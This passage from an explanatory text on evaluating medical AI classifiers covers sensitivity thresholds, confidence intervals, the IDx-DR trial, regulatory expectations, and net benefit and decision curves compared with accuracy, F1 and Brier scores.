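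That concession refers to the Brier score, the log-likelihood and related measures, so it supports ECE only a little. For ranking methods by one number, a strictly proper score has a clear advantage over ECE, on which a constant prediction can score best. ECE does isolate calibration from discrimination, which those scores don't, so it makes sense as a second column beside a proper score, but it is hard to defend as the only uncertainty measure in a table.

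ECE is easier to justify when there are many classes, since the guidance covers yes-or-no outcomes. For CIFAR-100, a full set of clinical plots would require 100 curves per model, one for each class, while top-label ECE is a single number that measures the gap between the model's confidence in its chosen class and its accuracy. This justification does not apply to retinopathy screening, where the decision to refer is yes-or-no. A slope and an O:E ratio would fit in a benchmark table as easily as ECE and would show the direction of each method's errors.

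The missing direction also matters less in a typical benchmark than it would in a clinic. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Under that assumption a model's average predicted risk should be about right, and Van Calster and colleagues agree that the O:E ratio and slope may be enough, without a plot, for a test on the same population. The main problem in that setting is the spread of the predictions, which is too wide in overconfident networks, and a single temperature can often correct it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that differences in overall confidence between models can hide other trends in their calibration, and that applying temperature scaling to each model before comparing them removes those differences. In data from another hospital the average predicted risk may be wrong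 as well, as it was for ADNEX. Changing the temperature moves the average only as a side effect of changing the spread, and can move it the wrong way, as it did for the retinopathy model. Correcting the average reliably requires a separate shift term, which logistic recalibration has and temperature scaling lacks.

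## Required sensitivity and specificity, and how surely they are known

Many screening systems tell the clinic only whether to refer a patient, without showing a probability. The manufacturer sets the decision threshold. A purchaser therefore needs to know the system's sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, and how uncertain both figures are, since they are estimated from a limited number of test patients.

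### AUC and the threshold in use

AUC is the average sensitivity across all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. A programme that requires at least 80% specificity cannot use false alarm rates above 20%, so four-fifths of the range that AUC averages over is irrelevant to it.

Take two invented models, with straight lines joining the points on each ROC curve:

| | Model A | Model B |
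|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 85% | 75% |
| Sensitivity at 60% specificity | 89% | 98% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Model B has the higher AUC, but model A is the better choice for a programme that requires 80% specificity. At that specificity, A misses 30 of 200 people with referable disease and B misses 50. B can match A's 85% sensitivity only if its specificity drops to about 71%. B is better only for a clinic that accepts false alarms for more than 30% of healthy people.

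AUC is still useful during development, when researchers seldom know which threshold a programme will choose. A partial AUC, which averages sensitivity over only the acceptable false alarm rates, is a reasonable compromise. Model A ranks first by partial AUC over false alarm rates up to 20%.

Testers have to fix a finished system's threshold before seeing the results. If they choose it afterwards, they can find one that catches 85% of the diseased patients in any test set, however poor the model. The 85% then results from their choice of threshold, and the sensitivity may be different in the next group of patients.

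### What a positive result means

A doctor with a flagged patient needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the disease. As in the earlier retinopathy example, it falls when the disease is rarer. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged people who are healthy. For a system with 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the results per 10,000 people tested are:

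| | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 1,700 | 425 |
| Healthy and flagged | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Diseased and missed | 300 | 75 |
| Positive predictive value | 52% | 18% |
| Negative predictive value | 96% | 99% |

The calculation is quicker with odds:

odds of disease after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

With 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a positive result multiplies the odds that a case is truly positive by 0.85 / 0.20, or 4.25. At 20% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:4 to slightly better than even, which gives a positive predictive value of about 52%. At 5% prevalence, they rise from 1:19 to only about 1:4.5. To keep the positive predictive value at 52% in the second population, the system would need a specificity of about 96% at the same sensitivity.

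The negative predictive value of 99% is less impressive than it looks, because 95% of that population is healthy to begin with.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, which may not be true. A population with less disease may also have milder disease, which is harder to see in a photograph.

### How many patients it takes to establish a floor

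A predicted probability of 0.5 for a photograph expresses uncertainty about one patient. A measured sensitivity of 90% is uncertain because another group of test patients would have given a different figure. Testing more patients reduces this sampling uncertainty but doesn't change the network's predictions. A system that outputs only "refer" or "don't refer" can therefore have a precisely measured sensitivity, while the sensitivity of a Bayesian network with elaborate estimates of its own uncertainty may be poorly known because it was tested on too few patients.

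A *confidence interval* expresses the uncertainty in a measured figure. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of studies. For a proportion such as sensitivity, one good choice is the Wilson interval. It contains every possible true value p that satisfies

|measured value − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of diseased patients. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the result.

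Suppose a programme requires at least 85% sensitivity, and a system catches 90 of 100 diseased patients. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. Because this includes values below 85%, the test has not shown that the system meets the requirement. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would catch at least 90 of 100 about one time in ten.

If the system catches 360 of 400, the measured sensitivity is again 90%, but the interval runs from about 87% to 93%, which establishes that the system meets the 85% floor. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would catch 360 or more less than one time in 200. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the width of the interval.

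Sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the disease. To find 400 of them, researchers must test about 2,000 people at 20% prevalence or 8,000 at 5%. They need even more diseased patients when the measured sensitivity is only slightly above the required minimum. If it is 87%, for example, they need roughly 1,200 to show that the true value is above 85%.

### The IDx-DR trial

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in any field of medicine. "Autonomous" means that no clinician has to interpret the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study behind the decision. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the study, and Abràmoff is affiliated with the company.

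The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none with a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care practices in the United States. After four hours of training, existing staff with no experience of photographing eyes took two pictures of each eye. If the system rejected the pictures three times, the staff dilated the patient's pupils and tried up to three more times. The system's final output was "disease detected", "disease not detected" or "insufficient quality". Disease meant retinopathy that was worse than mild, or swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), in at least one eye.

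The reference diagnosis came from better images than the system received. Certified photographers took stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice the area of the system's images, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. An outside contractor locked the system, including its threshold, before the trial began and denied the company access to the system and the results until the trial ended.

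Success required the trial to reject two hypotheses, that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%.

| | Value to rule out | "Endpoint" in the report | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both intervals lie wholly above the values to rule out, so the trial met its own criteria for success. But Abràmoff and colleagues also wrote that the system "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints", meaning 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The interval for specificity supports this. For sensitivity, only the point estimate is above 85%, and the interval extends more than three percentage points below it. In the statistical plan, 85% was the alternative hypothesis, the sensitivity the planners assumed when calculating how many patients to recruit.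 The system caught 173 of 198 diseased patients, but it would have had to catch 179 to establish a sensitivity above 85%.

The required sensitivity of 75% is higher than ophthalmologists averaged in earlier studies when they examined the eye directly, which was 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. The system found 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight, but with so few cases the interval for this sensitivity runs from 86% to almost 100%.

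The sensitivity and specificity come from the 819 people with both a reference diagnosis and a usable result from the system. A further 33 had a reference diagnosis, but the system rejected their pictures. Abràmoff and colleagues left them out of both measures and reported them through a third one, "imageability", which was 819 of 852, or 96.1%. Ten of the 33 had the disease. The trial's counts allow three ways of treating them:

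| Patients with unusable pictures | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Counted as referred | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |
| Diseased ones counted as missed | 83.2% (173 of 208) | not affected if left out |

The first row differs slightly from the official results, which come from a regression model. The second row describes a clinic that sends everyone with unusable pictures to a specialist. The third applies if those patients go home and never return. The system's sensitivity in use therefore depends partly on what the clinic does with patients whose pictures are unusable.

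Another 40 people had no completed reference diagnosis. In a worst-case analysis that assumed the system was wrong about every one of them, sensitivity was 80.7%, with a reported interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, still above 75%. That interval looks too narrow, because the percentage implies about 214 diseased patients, for whom the usual calculation gives roughly 75% to 86%. The lower end would then be right at the 75% limit. Almost half of the people left out for either reason had clouded lenses or lenses that graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of those in the analysis.

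Prevalence in the trial was about 24%, partly because the statistician began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar midway through to get enough diseased patients. Prevalence was 32% in this group and 19% among the others. Of the people the system flagged, 73% had the disease. At 5% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 33% would.

An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity and an AUC of 0.980 on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial to a stricter reference diagnosis, less experienced photographers and less favourable patient selection. A hospital that planned from the laboratory figure would expect the system to miss 3 of every 100 cases, but in the trial it missed about 13.

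A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients took part, not for doubt about the reference diagnosis. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a 2026 review, describes a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of the same product, now called LumineticsCore, ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard. That range is wider than the trial's interval, and recruiting more patients would not narrow it.

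### What regulators ask for

The pass marks for IDx-DR came out of discussions between the trial's designers and the FDA. The agency's general recommendations for AI devices are in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft that is "not for implementation". The FDA announced it on 7 January 2025 and had not finalized it by the start of October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. For fiscal 2026, the FDA planned to finish it only if resources allowed, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

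The draft first distinguishes two meanings of "validation". Machine-learning researchers often use the word for the data on which they tune a model. In US device regulation, it means objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and the FDA asks manufacturers to avoid the machine-learning sense in their applications. A model with excellent "validation accuracy" in a paper may therefore not have been validated in the regulatory sense.

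The FDA wants manufacturers to keep test data separate from development and generally to take it from different sites. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and asks for separate results for patient subgroups. If users can switch between preset operating points, the manufacturer should report the range of performance and explain how it chose the points for the device's intended use. Manufacturers should also describe the uncertainty in the reference diagnosis, including how much clinicians disagree when they supply it, which was the problem in the Dutch study. The evidence needed for authorization varies by device.

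The director of the FDA's device centre has also said that developers should validate AI in the population that will use it, MedTech Dive reported. Separate guidance covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance, such as updates to improve performance. The FDA issued the final version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

The FDA is at an earlier stage with devices built on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a two-stage proposal. A manufacturer would first benchmark the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication outside the clinic. It would then provide "clinical confirmation", evidence from real or clinically representative conditions, which could range from a retrospective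 study of patient records to a randomized trial. A good benchmark score would therefore not be enough by itself. The discussion paper does not commit the FDA to this approach.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum and does not specify which metrics to use. The Act, as adopted in 2024, treats medical AI as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. As of October 2026, these requirements did not yet apply to such devices.

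### Error bars from repeated training

Machine-learning papers often report a result as, say, 90.0 ± 0.3. The second number often measures how much the results vary when researchers train the same network several times with different *seeds*, though readers may take it for uncertainty about performance on patients. A seed is a number that controls the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images.

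Suppose five training runs produce networks that catch 89, 90, 90, 90 and 91 of the same 100 diseased patients. The mean is 90%, with a standard error over seeds of 0.3 percentage points. For any one of these networks, the interval over patients is about ten points wide or more. Fifty more training runs would shrink the standard error over seeds further, but the sensitivity estimate would still rest on the same 100 patients.

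The two measures support different claims. A claim that a training method works well needs evidence that the result does not depend on a lucky seed. A hospital uses a single trained network, so variation between seeds no longer matters, but it does need to know how precisely the test measured that network's performance on patients. A claim that one training method is better than another for a whole patient population needs both measures.

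### Claims of superiority at MICCAI

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation at the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. Segmentation means outlining a structure, such as a tumour, in an image. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1.

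Some 83% of the papers claimed to beat the state of the art, but 55% gave no measure of variability and only one paper gave confidence intervals. About a fifth gave a standard deviation, but most of these did not explain how they calculated it, so a reader could not tell whether it measured variation across patients or across training runs. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that the FDA's recommendations stress confidence intervals, so a regulator would look for them.

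They then estimated the missing intervals. In results from an earlier competition, the mean Dice score predicted the spread of scores across images fairly well, and the relation also worked on 56 other competitions. For the 77 papers with enough detail, the top method's 95% interval had a median width of 0.03, while its median lead over the runner-up was 0.01. In 65% of these papers, the runner-up's mean was inside the top method's interval.

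Those leads may still be real. Researchers test both methods on the same images, and a difficult image tends to lower both scores, so they can measure the gap between the scores more precisely than either score alone. Christodoulou and colleagues treat the precision of each score and whether one method outperforms the other as separate questions.

How surely one classifier can be ranked above another depends on how many errors they share. Suppose one gets 455 of 500 images right (91%) and another gets 450 (90%). If they share 40 errors, the first alone is right on 10 images and the second alone on 5. Assuming no prior reason to favour either, the chance that the first is not really better is then about 10%. If they share only 4 errors, the first alone is right on 46 images and the second alone on 41, and the chance rises to about 30%.

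In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of calculation to MICCAI 2023 papers, this time including classification papers. The typical classification paper they found had 500 test images and a lead of one percentage point, as in the invented example.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 126 | 221 |
| Median number of test images | 500 | 62 |
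| Papers with a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Chance of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Chance of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

Segmentation comparisons are more reliable despite smaller test sets, because each image gets a graded score, while in classification each image is only right or wrong. To support a lead of 0.01 at the 5% level, a typical classification paper would need at least eight times as many test images, and a typical segmentation paper about ten times as many.

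The 86% is the share of classification papers whose evidence leaves more than a 5% chance that the new method is no better than the competing method. This includes papers where the chance is 6%, even though their claims are probably true. The 58% in the last row is more worrying because those papers give little reason to believe the ranking.

The estimates also depend on how often two methods are right on the same images, which papers do not report. Christodoulou and colleagues used typical values from other datasets, including a private one for classification, and got similar results when they varied these values. The calculation leaves out other practices that make a new method look better, such as testing many versions on the test set and publishing the best, so the real situation could be worse.

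With enough images, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a larger test set would not be enough to show that a difference matters. The 2024 paper suggests using the *superiority margin* from clinical trials, where researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then check whether the interval excludes all smaller differences.

### Thousands of frames from a few patients

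All these calculations treat test cases as independent, which is a poor assumption for medical video. Two neighbouring frames from one operation show the same patient, surgeon and instruments, so the second adds little evidence to the first. The standard correction for a mean score multiplies its variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of frames per patient and ρ is the correlation between scores of frames from the same patient. With 223 frames per patient, a correlation of only 0.02 multiplies the variance by 5.4 and makes the interval 2.3 times as wide.

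Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, measured the effect on real data. They calculated bootstrap intervals in two ways: by resampling individual frames, and by resampling whole videos and then frames within them. On an instrument segmentation test with 2,231 frames from ten videos, the second method gave Dice intervals 2.3 times as wide. On a surgical action recognition test with 3,946 frames from 45 videos, it gave an interval 13 times as wide for the main precision score. Resampling only individual frames would therefore have greatly understated the uncertainty in that score.

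The IDx-DR trial avoided the problem by counting one result per patient, based on the worse eye. A study that counted eyes or photographs would need the correction.

The same project asked 92 experts from surgery, computer vision and data science to agree on a catalogue of common mistakes in testing surgical AI, then looked for those mistakes in 46 papers from MICCAI 2023. The median test set had 22 videos, and only one paper reported confidence intervals. Of the studies with grouped data, 5% accounted for the grouping. Reinke and colleagues repeated a simpler version of the review on 89 papers from MICCAI 2025 and found no general improvement. The share of papers that left it unclear whether they had kept an untouched test set rose from 37% to 74%.

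An overall average can hide poor performance in particular conditions. In frames where surgical instruments crossed, the Dice score for outlining each instrument fell by a median of 0.34 across seven algorithms, and by 0.52 for one of them. Only 260 of the 2,231 frames showed crossing instruments, so the overall scores barely reflected the problem. A correct interval around the overall score would not have revealed it either, which is a good reason for the FDA's request for subgroup results.

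## Net benefit: weighing missed cases against false alarms

When one system catches more disease and another raises fewer false alarms, the better choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. Net benefit includes this comparison in the score, using the risk of disease at which a doctor would act. Sensitivity and specificity leave it out, however precisely they are measured.

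### From a threshold to an exchange rate

Suppose a doctor refers every patient whose risk of a disease is at least 10% to a specialist. Among ten patients whose risk is exactly 10%, on average one is ill and nine are healthy. If the doctor is undecided about referring patients at that risk, the benefit to the one ill patient must equal the total harm of nine unnecessary referrals. A 10% threshold therefore means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case.

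*Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the general rule. Let P be the profit from treating someone who has the disease, L the loss from treating someone who doesn't, and r the patient's risk. Treatment makes sense when the expected profit exceeds the expected loss:

r × P > (1 − r) × L

The decision threshold p is the risk at which the two sides are equal, so L/P is the odds at the threshold, p/(1 − p), which is 1/9 at 10%, 1/4 at 20% and 1 at 50%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

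Among n people tested, the true positives (TP) bring a total profit of TP × P, and the false positives (FP) a total loss of FP × L. Subtracting the loss and dividing by P and by n gives

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The clinic needs to know only the ratio between P and L, which the threshold gives. For a model that outputs probabilities, the threshold also determines who counts as positive. Missed cases don't appear in the formula, but they still count because each one means losing the benefit of a true positive. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this benefit is the difference between treating an ill person and leaving that person untreated.

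### Two tests and two thresholds

Suppose two tests are available for 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Cases found | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 92.5% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.045 | 0.059 |

At a 10% threshold, test A's net benefit is 90/1,000 − (180/1,000) × 1/9, or 0.090 − 0.020. At 20%, each false alarm counts for a quarter of a case instead of a ninth, so the deduction rises to 0.045.

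A is the better test for a doctor who acts at a 10% risk, even though B is far more accurate. Compared with B, A finds 20 more cases and raises 135 more false alarms, or 6.75 per extra case. A doctor with a 10% threshold accepts up to nine false alarms per extra case, while a doctor with a 20% threshold accepts up to four. The two tests are equally good at a threshold of about 13%.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per person tested. A score of 0.070 means that using test A is worth as much as finding 70 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms.

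### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed plotting net benefit against the threshold. The plot needs only the data on which researchers test the model. It includes two lines for strategies that need no model: "treat all", which acts on everyone, and "treat none", which acts on nobody and always scores zero. For the two tests above, the curves pass through these values:

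| Threshold | Treat all | Test A | Test B | Treat none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.500 | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0 |

For a doctor who would act at a 1% risk, treating everyone has a higher net benefit than using either test. For a doctor who would wait until the risk reached 40%, test B has the highest net benefit, and following test A is worse than treating nobody.

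Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference". By their rule, a test or model should be recommended if it has the highest benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. In their example with two tests, test A qualifies if that range is 5% to 10%, but neither test qualifies if it is 5% to 20%.

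Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that both comparisons can be made with simple checks on the observed data. A model beats treating nobody exactly when the share of flagged people who are ill is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the share of unflagged people who are ill is below the threshold. With test A, 33% of flagged people (90 of 270) and 1.4% of unflagged people (10 of 730) are ill, so the test beats both defaults at any threshold between those two values.

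A miscalibrated model can fail to meet either condition. The retinopathy model from the calibration example gave 670 people a risk of 2%, although 4.5% of them were ill. A clinic that refers people at a risk of 3% or more would refer none of them and get a net benefit of 0.165, compared with 0.175 for referring everyone. The model also gave 160 people a risk of 90%, although only 75% of them were ill. At a threshold of 80%, its net benefit is −0.040, which is worse than referring nobody. No eye clinic would use a threshold that high, but the first failure could matter in practice. After logistic recalibration, the model would refer everyone at 3% and nobody at 80%, which matches the better default in each case.

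A model whose predictions are all too low is most likely to have a lower net benefit than "treat all" at thresholds below the prevalence, while one whose predictions are all too high is most likely to have a lower net benefit than "treat none" at thresholds above it. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) calculated the size of the effect for a disease with 20% prevalence by shifting one model's predictions up or down without changing its AUC of 0.75.

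| | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.139 |
| Predictions too high | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 | 0.171 |
| Predictions too low | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.154 |
| Predictions far too low | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| Treat all | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.000 | 0.800 |

At a 10% threshold, both models that underestimate risk do worse than treating everyone, so a hospital that chose one of them for its AUC would be better off with no model.

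A good model can also add little if the default is already good. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, has a net benefit of 0.443 at a 10% threshold. But almost half the women in that study had a malignant tumour, so the default of performing the more extensive surgery on all of them would have a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women, after allowing for the cancers the model misses. Recalibrating ADNEX raised its net benefit to 0.444, even though its accuracy fell.

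### The argument against accuracy and F1

Critics of accuracy and the F1 score argue that neither can justify putting a model into use. The argument runs:

1. Using a model means acting on the people it flags, when the clinic could instead act on everyone, act on nobody or use another model.
2. The model is worth using only if it does more good, after subtracting the harm, than the best of these alternatives.
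3. Working that out requires an exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms.
4. The exchange rate has to reflect what the two errors do to patients.
5. The exchange rates in accuracy and F1 do not.

It follows that a high accuracy or F1 score doesn't show that a model is worth using.

The fifth premise is easy to check for accuracy, which trades the errors one for one and so fits only a threshold of 50%. F1 is less obvious. In terms of counts, with FN for the missed cases, it is

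F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Flagging one more ill person along with k healthy ones raises F1 only if k is less than 2/F1 − 1. Test B has an F1 of 0.65, so the limit is about two false alarms per extra case. Test A finds more cases but adds 6.75 false alarms for each, so its F1 is only 0.49. If the starting F1 were 0.30, the limit would be nearly six. The limit therefore depends on the model's current F1, not on how much a missed case harms a patient.

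*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) compares four hypothetical cancer tests at 20% prevalence, for doctors whose risk threshold for doing a biopsy is between 5% and 10%. The test with the best F1, 60%, had 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit was 0.111, the same as doing a biopsy on everyone. A test with 99% sensitivity and 47% specificity had the highest net benefit, 0.151, but an F1 of only 48%.

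A defender of these metrics can question the third premise. If one model finds more cases than another and raises fewer false alarms, we can rank them without an exchange rate, and accuracy, F1 and net benefit all give the same ranking. But the better model might still be worse than treating everyone or treating nobody, and checking that does require an exchange rate.

The more usual defence is to adjust the metric. Accuracy with suitable weights on the two errors ranks models as net benefit does, so the argument applies only to the unweighted version. F1 belongs to a family of scores with a parameter β that sets the relative importance of sensitivity. Assel and Vickers found that β = 3 put their four tests in the right order at 20% prevalence. At 12.5%, the same β ranked the test with 99% sensitivity above one with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, although each extra cancer found now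 required about 11 biopsies and the doctors would accept at most 10. Choosing β therefore requires knowing the prevalence in advance and adjusting for it, whereas net benefit's threshold depends only on the consequences of the errors. Few people adjust β. A search of PubMed, the medical literature database, found 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score".

Accuracy is just as entrenched in machine learning. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy appeared in more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. AUC was the most common metric at CHIL, a health conference.

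### Objections to net benefit

Net benefit depends on a threshold, and clinicians disagree about which threshold to use. When Van Calster and colleagues consulted clinicians from several countries about ADNEX, the reasonable range ran from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary extensive operations per cancer treated, while a 40% threshold means accepting only 1.5. ADNEX beat both defaults throughout that range, so the disagreement didn't affect whether to use it. It would affect the choice between tests A and B, because their decision curves cross at 13% and can't be used to determine which threshold is right.

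Researchers can also extend the curve to thresholds nobody would use. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* concerns patients who might skip a CT scan of the heart's arteries and go straight to an invasive examination. Its curves run from 0% to 95%, and a clinician with a 95% threshold would want 19 true cases for every false alarm. The study also reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at five thresholds between 5% and 30%, which are easier to compare with real preferences.

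Another objection is that patients differ. Some differ in their preferences, and a patient who dreads surgery can use a higher threshold. But Assel and colleagues acknowledge that net benefit also assumes that the benefits and harms of treatment don't vary much from patient to patient. In retinopathy screening, net benefit counts a missed case of moderate disease the same as a missed case of proliferative disease, which is much closer to blindness. Two models with the same net benefit could therefore leave very different amounts of sight at risk, and readers would need results by disease grade to tell them apart.

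The formula also assumes that the clinic can act on everyone the model flags. Test A flags 270 people per 1,000 and test B flags 115. Suppose the specialists can see only 115. Since test A gives only a yes or no, the clinic would have to choose 115 of its 270 at random and would find about 38 cases, compared with 70 using test B. B is then better, even for a doctor with a 10% threshold. If the clinic fills a fixed number of appointments, every extra case found replaces a false alarm, so the best model is the one that finds the most cases in those appointments, whatever the exchange rate. Flores and colleagues recommend metrics of this kind when capacity is fixed and known.

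Finally, net benefit depends on the population in which it is measured. If prevalence fell from 10% to 5% and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, test A's net benefit at a 10% threshold would be 0.024 and test B's 0.030, which reverses their order. The reversal is correct because, with fewer ill people to find, each extra case A detects comes with more than 14 extra false alarms. A hospital therefore can't simply adopt another hospital's decision curve. The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, so raw scores aren't comparable between hospitals where prevalence differs. Some researchers divide by prevalence to put the scores on a common scale, but that removes information about how many people the model could help.

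Statisticians disagree about whether to put confidence intervals around net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues want intervals for most measures but note that using them for clinical utility contradicts the principles of decision analysis. A clinic that has to choose today should pick the option with the highest estimated net benefit, however small or uncertain its lead. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, since another sample of patients would give a different curve. A clinic that could wait for more data, or that would find it expensive to switch systems, has good reason to want the interval.

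### One threshold or an average over many

Someone who develops a model often doesn't know which threshold its users will choose. The Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, offers a way round this because it is itself an average over thresholds. To see why, let a false alarm cost p and a missed case cost 1 − p, which keeps the exchange rate that the threshold p implies. The average cost per person is then

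cost = p × FP/n + (1 − p) × FN/n

and net benefit equals prevalence − cost/(1 − p). At any one threshold, cost and net benefit therefore rank models identically on the same patients.

If a healthy person has a predicted risk of 0.3, the model raises a false alarm at every threshold up to 0.3, with a loss equal to the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss is 0.3²/2, or 0.045, which is half of the 0.09 that this person adds to the Brier score. The same holds for ill people, so the Brier score is twice the average loss when every threshold counts equally. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state this result, though their proof includes it. The omission doesn't affect rankings. The log-likelihood is a similar average that gives more weight to very low and very high thresholds.

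Assel and colleagues object that most of those thresholds are irrelevant. Half of the Brier score's average comes from thresholds above 50%, which nobody would use for a dangerous disease with a mild treatment. In their table, the model that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it (0.154 against 0.171), but at a 10% threshold it has a lower net benefit than both the other model and treating everyone. They say they still use the Brier score in the early stages of building models.

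Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and propose averaging over only the plausible thresholds, from a to b. The calculation is short. Raise every prediction below a to a, lower every prediction above b to b, and compute the Brier score. Then do the same with the actual outcomes in place of the predictions, which gives the best score possible under those limits, and subtract:

average cost from a to b = (limited Brier score − best possible limited score) / (2 × (b − a))

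Restricting the thresholds changes the result in the calibration example, where 1,000 people had a true risk of 10%. One model predicted 5% for everyone and the other predicted 15%, and both had a Brier score of 0.0925. Over thresholds from 5% to 10%, the average loss is 0.0925 for the first model and 0.0675 for the second. The second model therefore ranks higher on the restricted score, as it should, because it leads doctors to treat, which is right at those thresholds.

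Flores and colleagues tried the method on models that predict breast cancer, where doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women above a certain risk. Published thresholds include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Of four models, one that the team had adapted to a 2% threshold had by far the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others). But over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it had the best restricted score, about 18% lower than the rest. The result comes from one dataset, and none of the models distinguished well between women who developed cancer and those who didn't (the AUCs were between 0.57 and 0.61), but it shows that the choice of range can reverse a ranking.

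Flores and colleagues object to averaging net benefit itself over the plausible range of thresholds, because net benefit always counts a true positive as one unit. If patients agree on the value of survival but disagree about how burdensome the treatment is, the value of treating an ill person should fall as the burden rises. Their cost measure accounts for this by giving a true positive a net value of 1 − p. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, that value falls only from 0.95 to 0.80, so the two averages will usually rank models the same way unless their scores are close.

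A decision curve is still needed when the average covers only a restricted range of thresholds. In the example with a true risk of 10%, widening the range to 5% to 15% gives both models an average loss of 0.09, although each is better on one side of 10%. An average is useful for ranking many models before anyone has chosen a threshold, but a clinic that knows its threshold should read the curve at that point.

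## Referring uncertain cases to an expert

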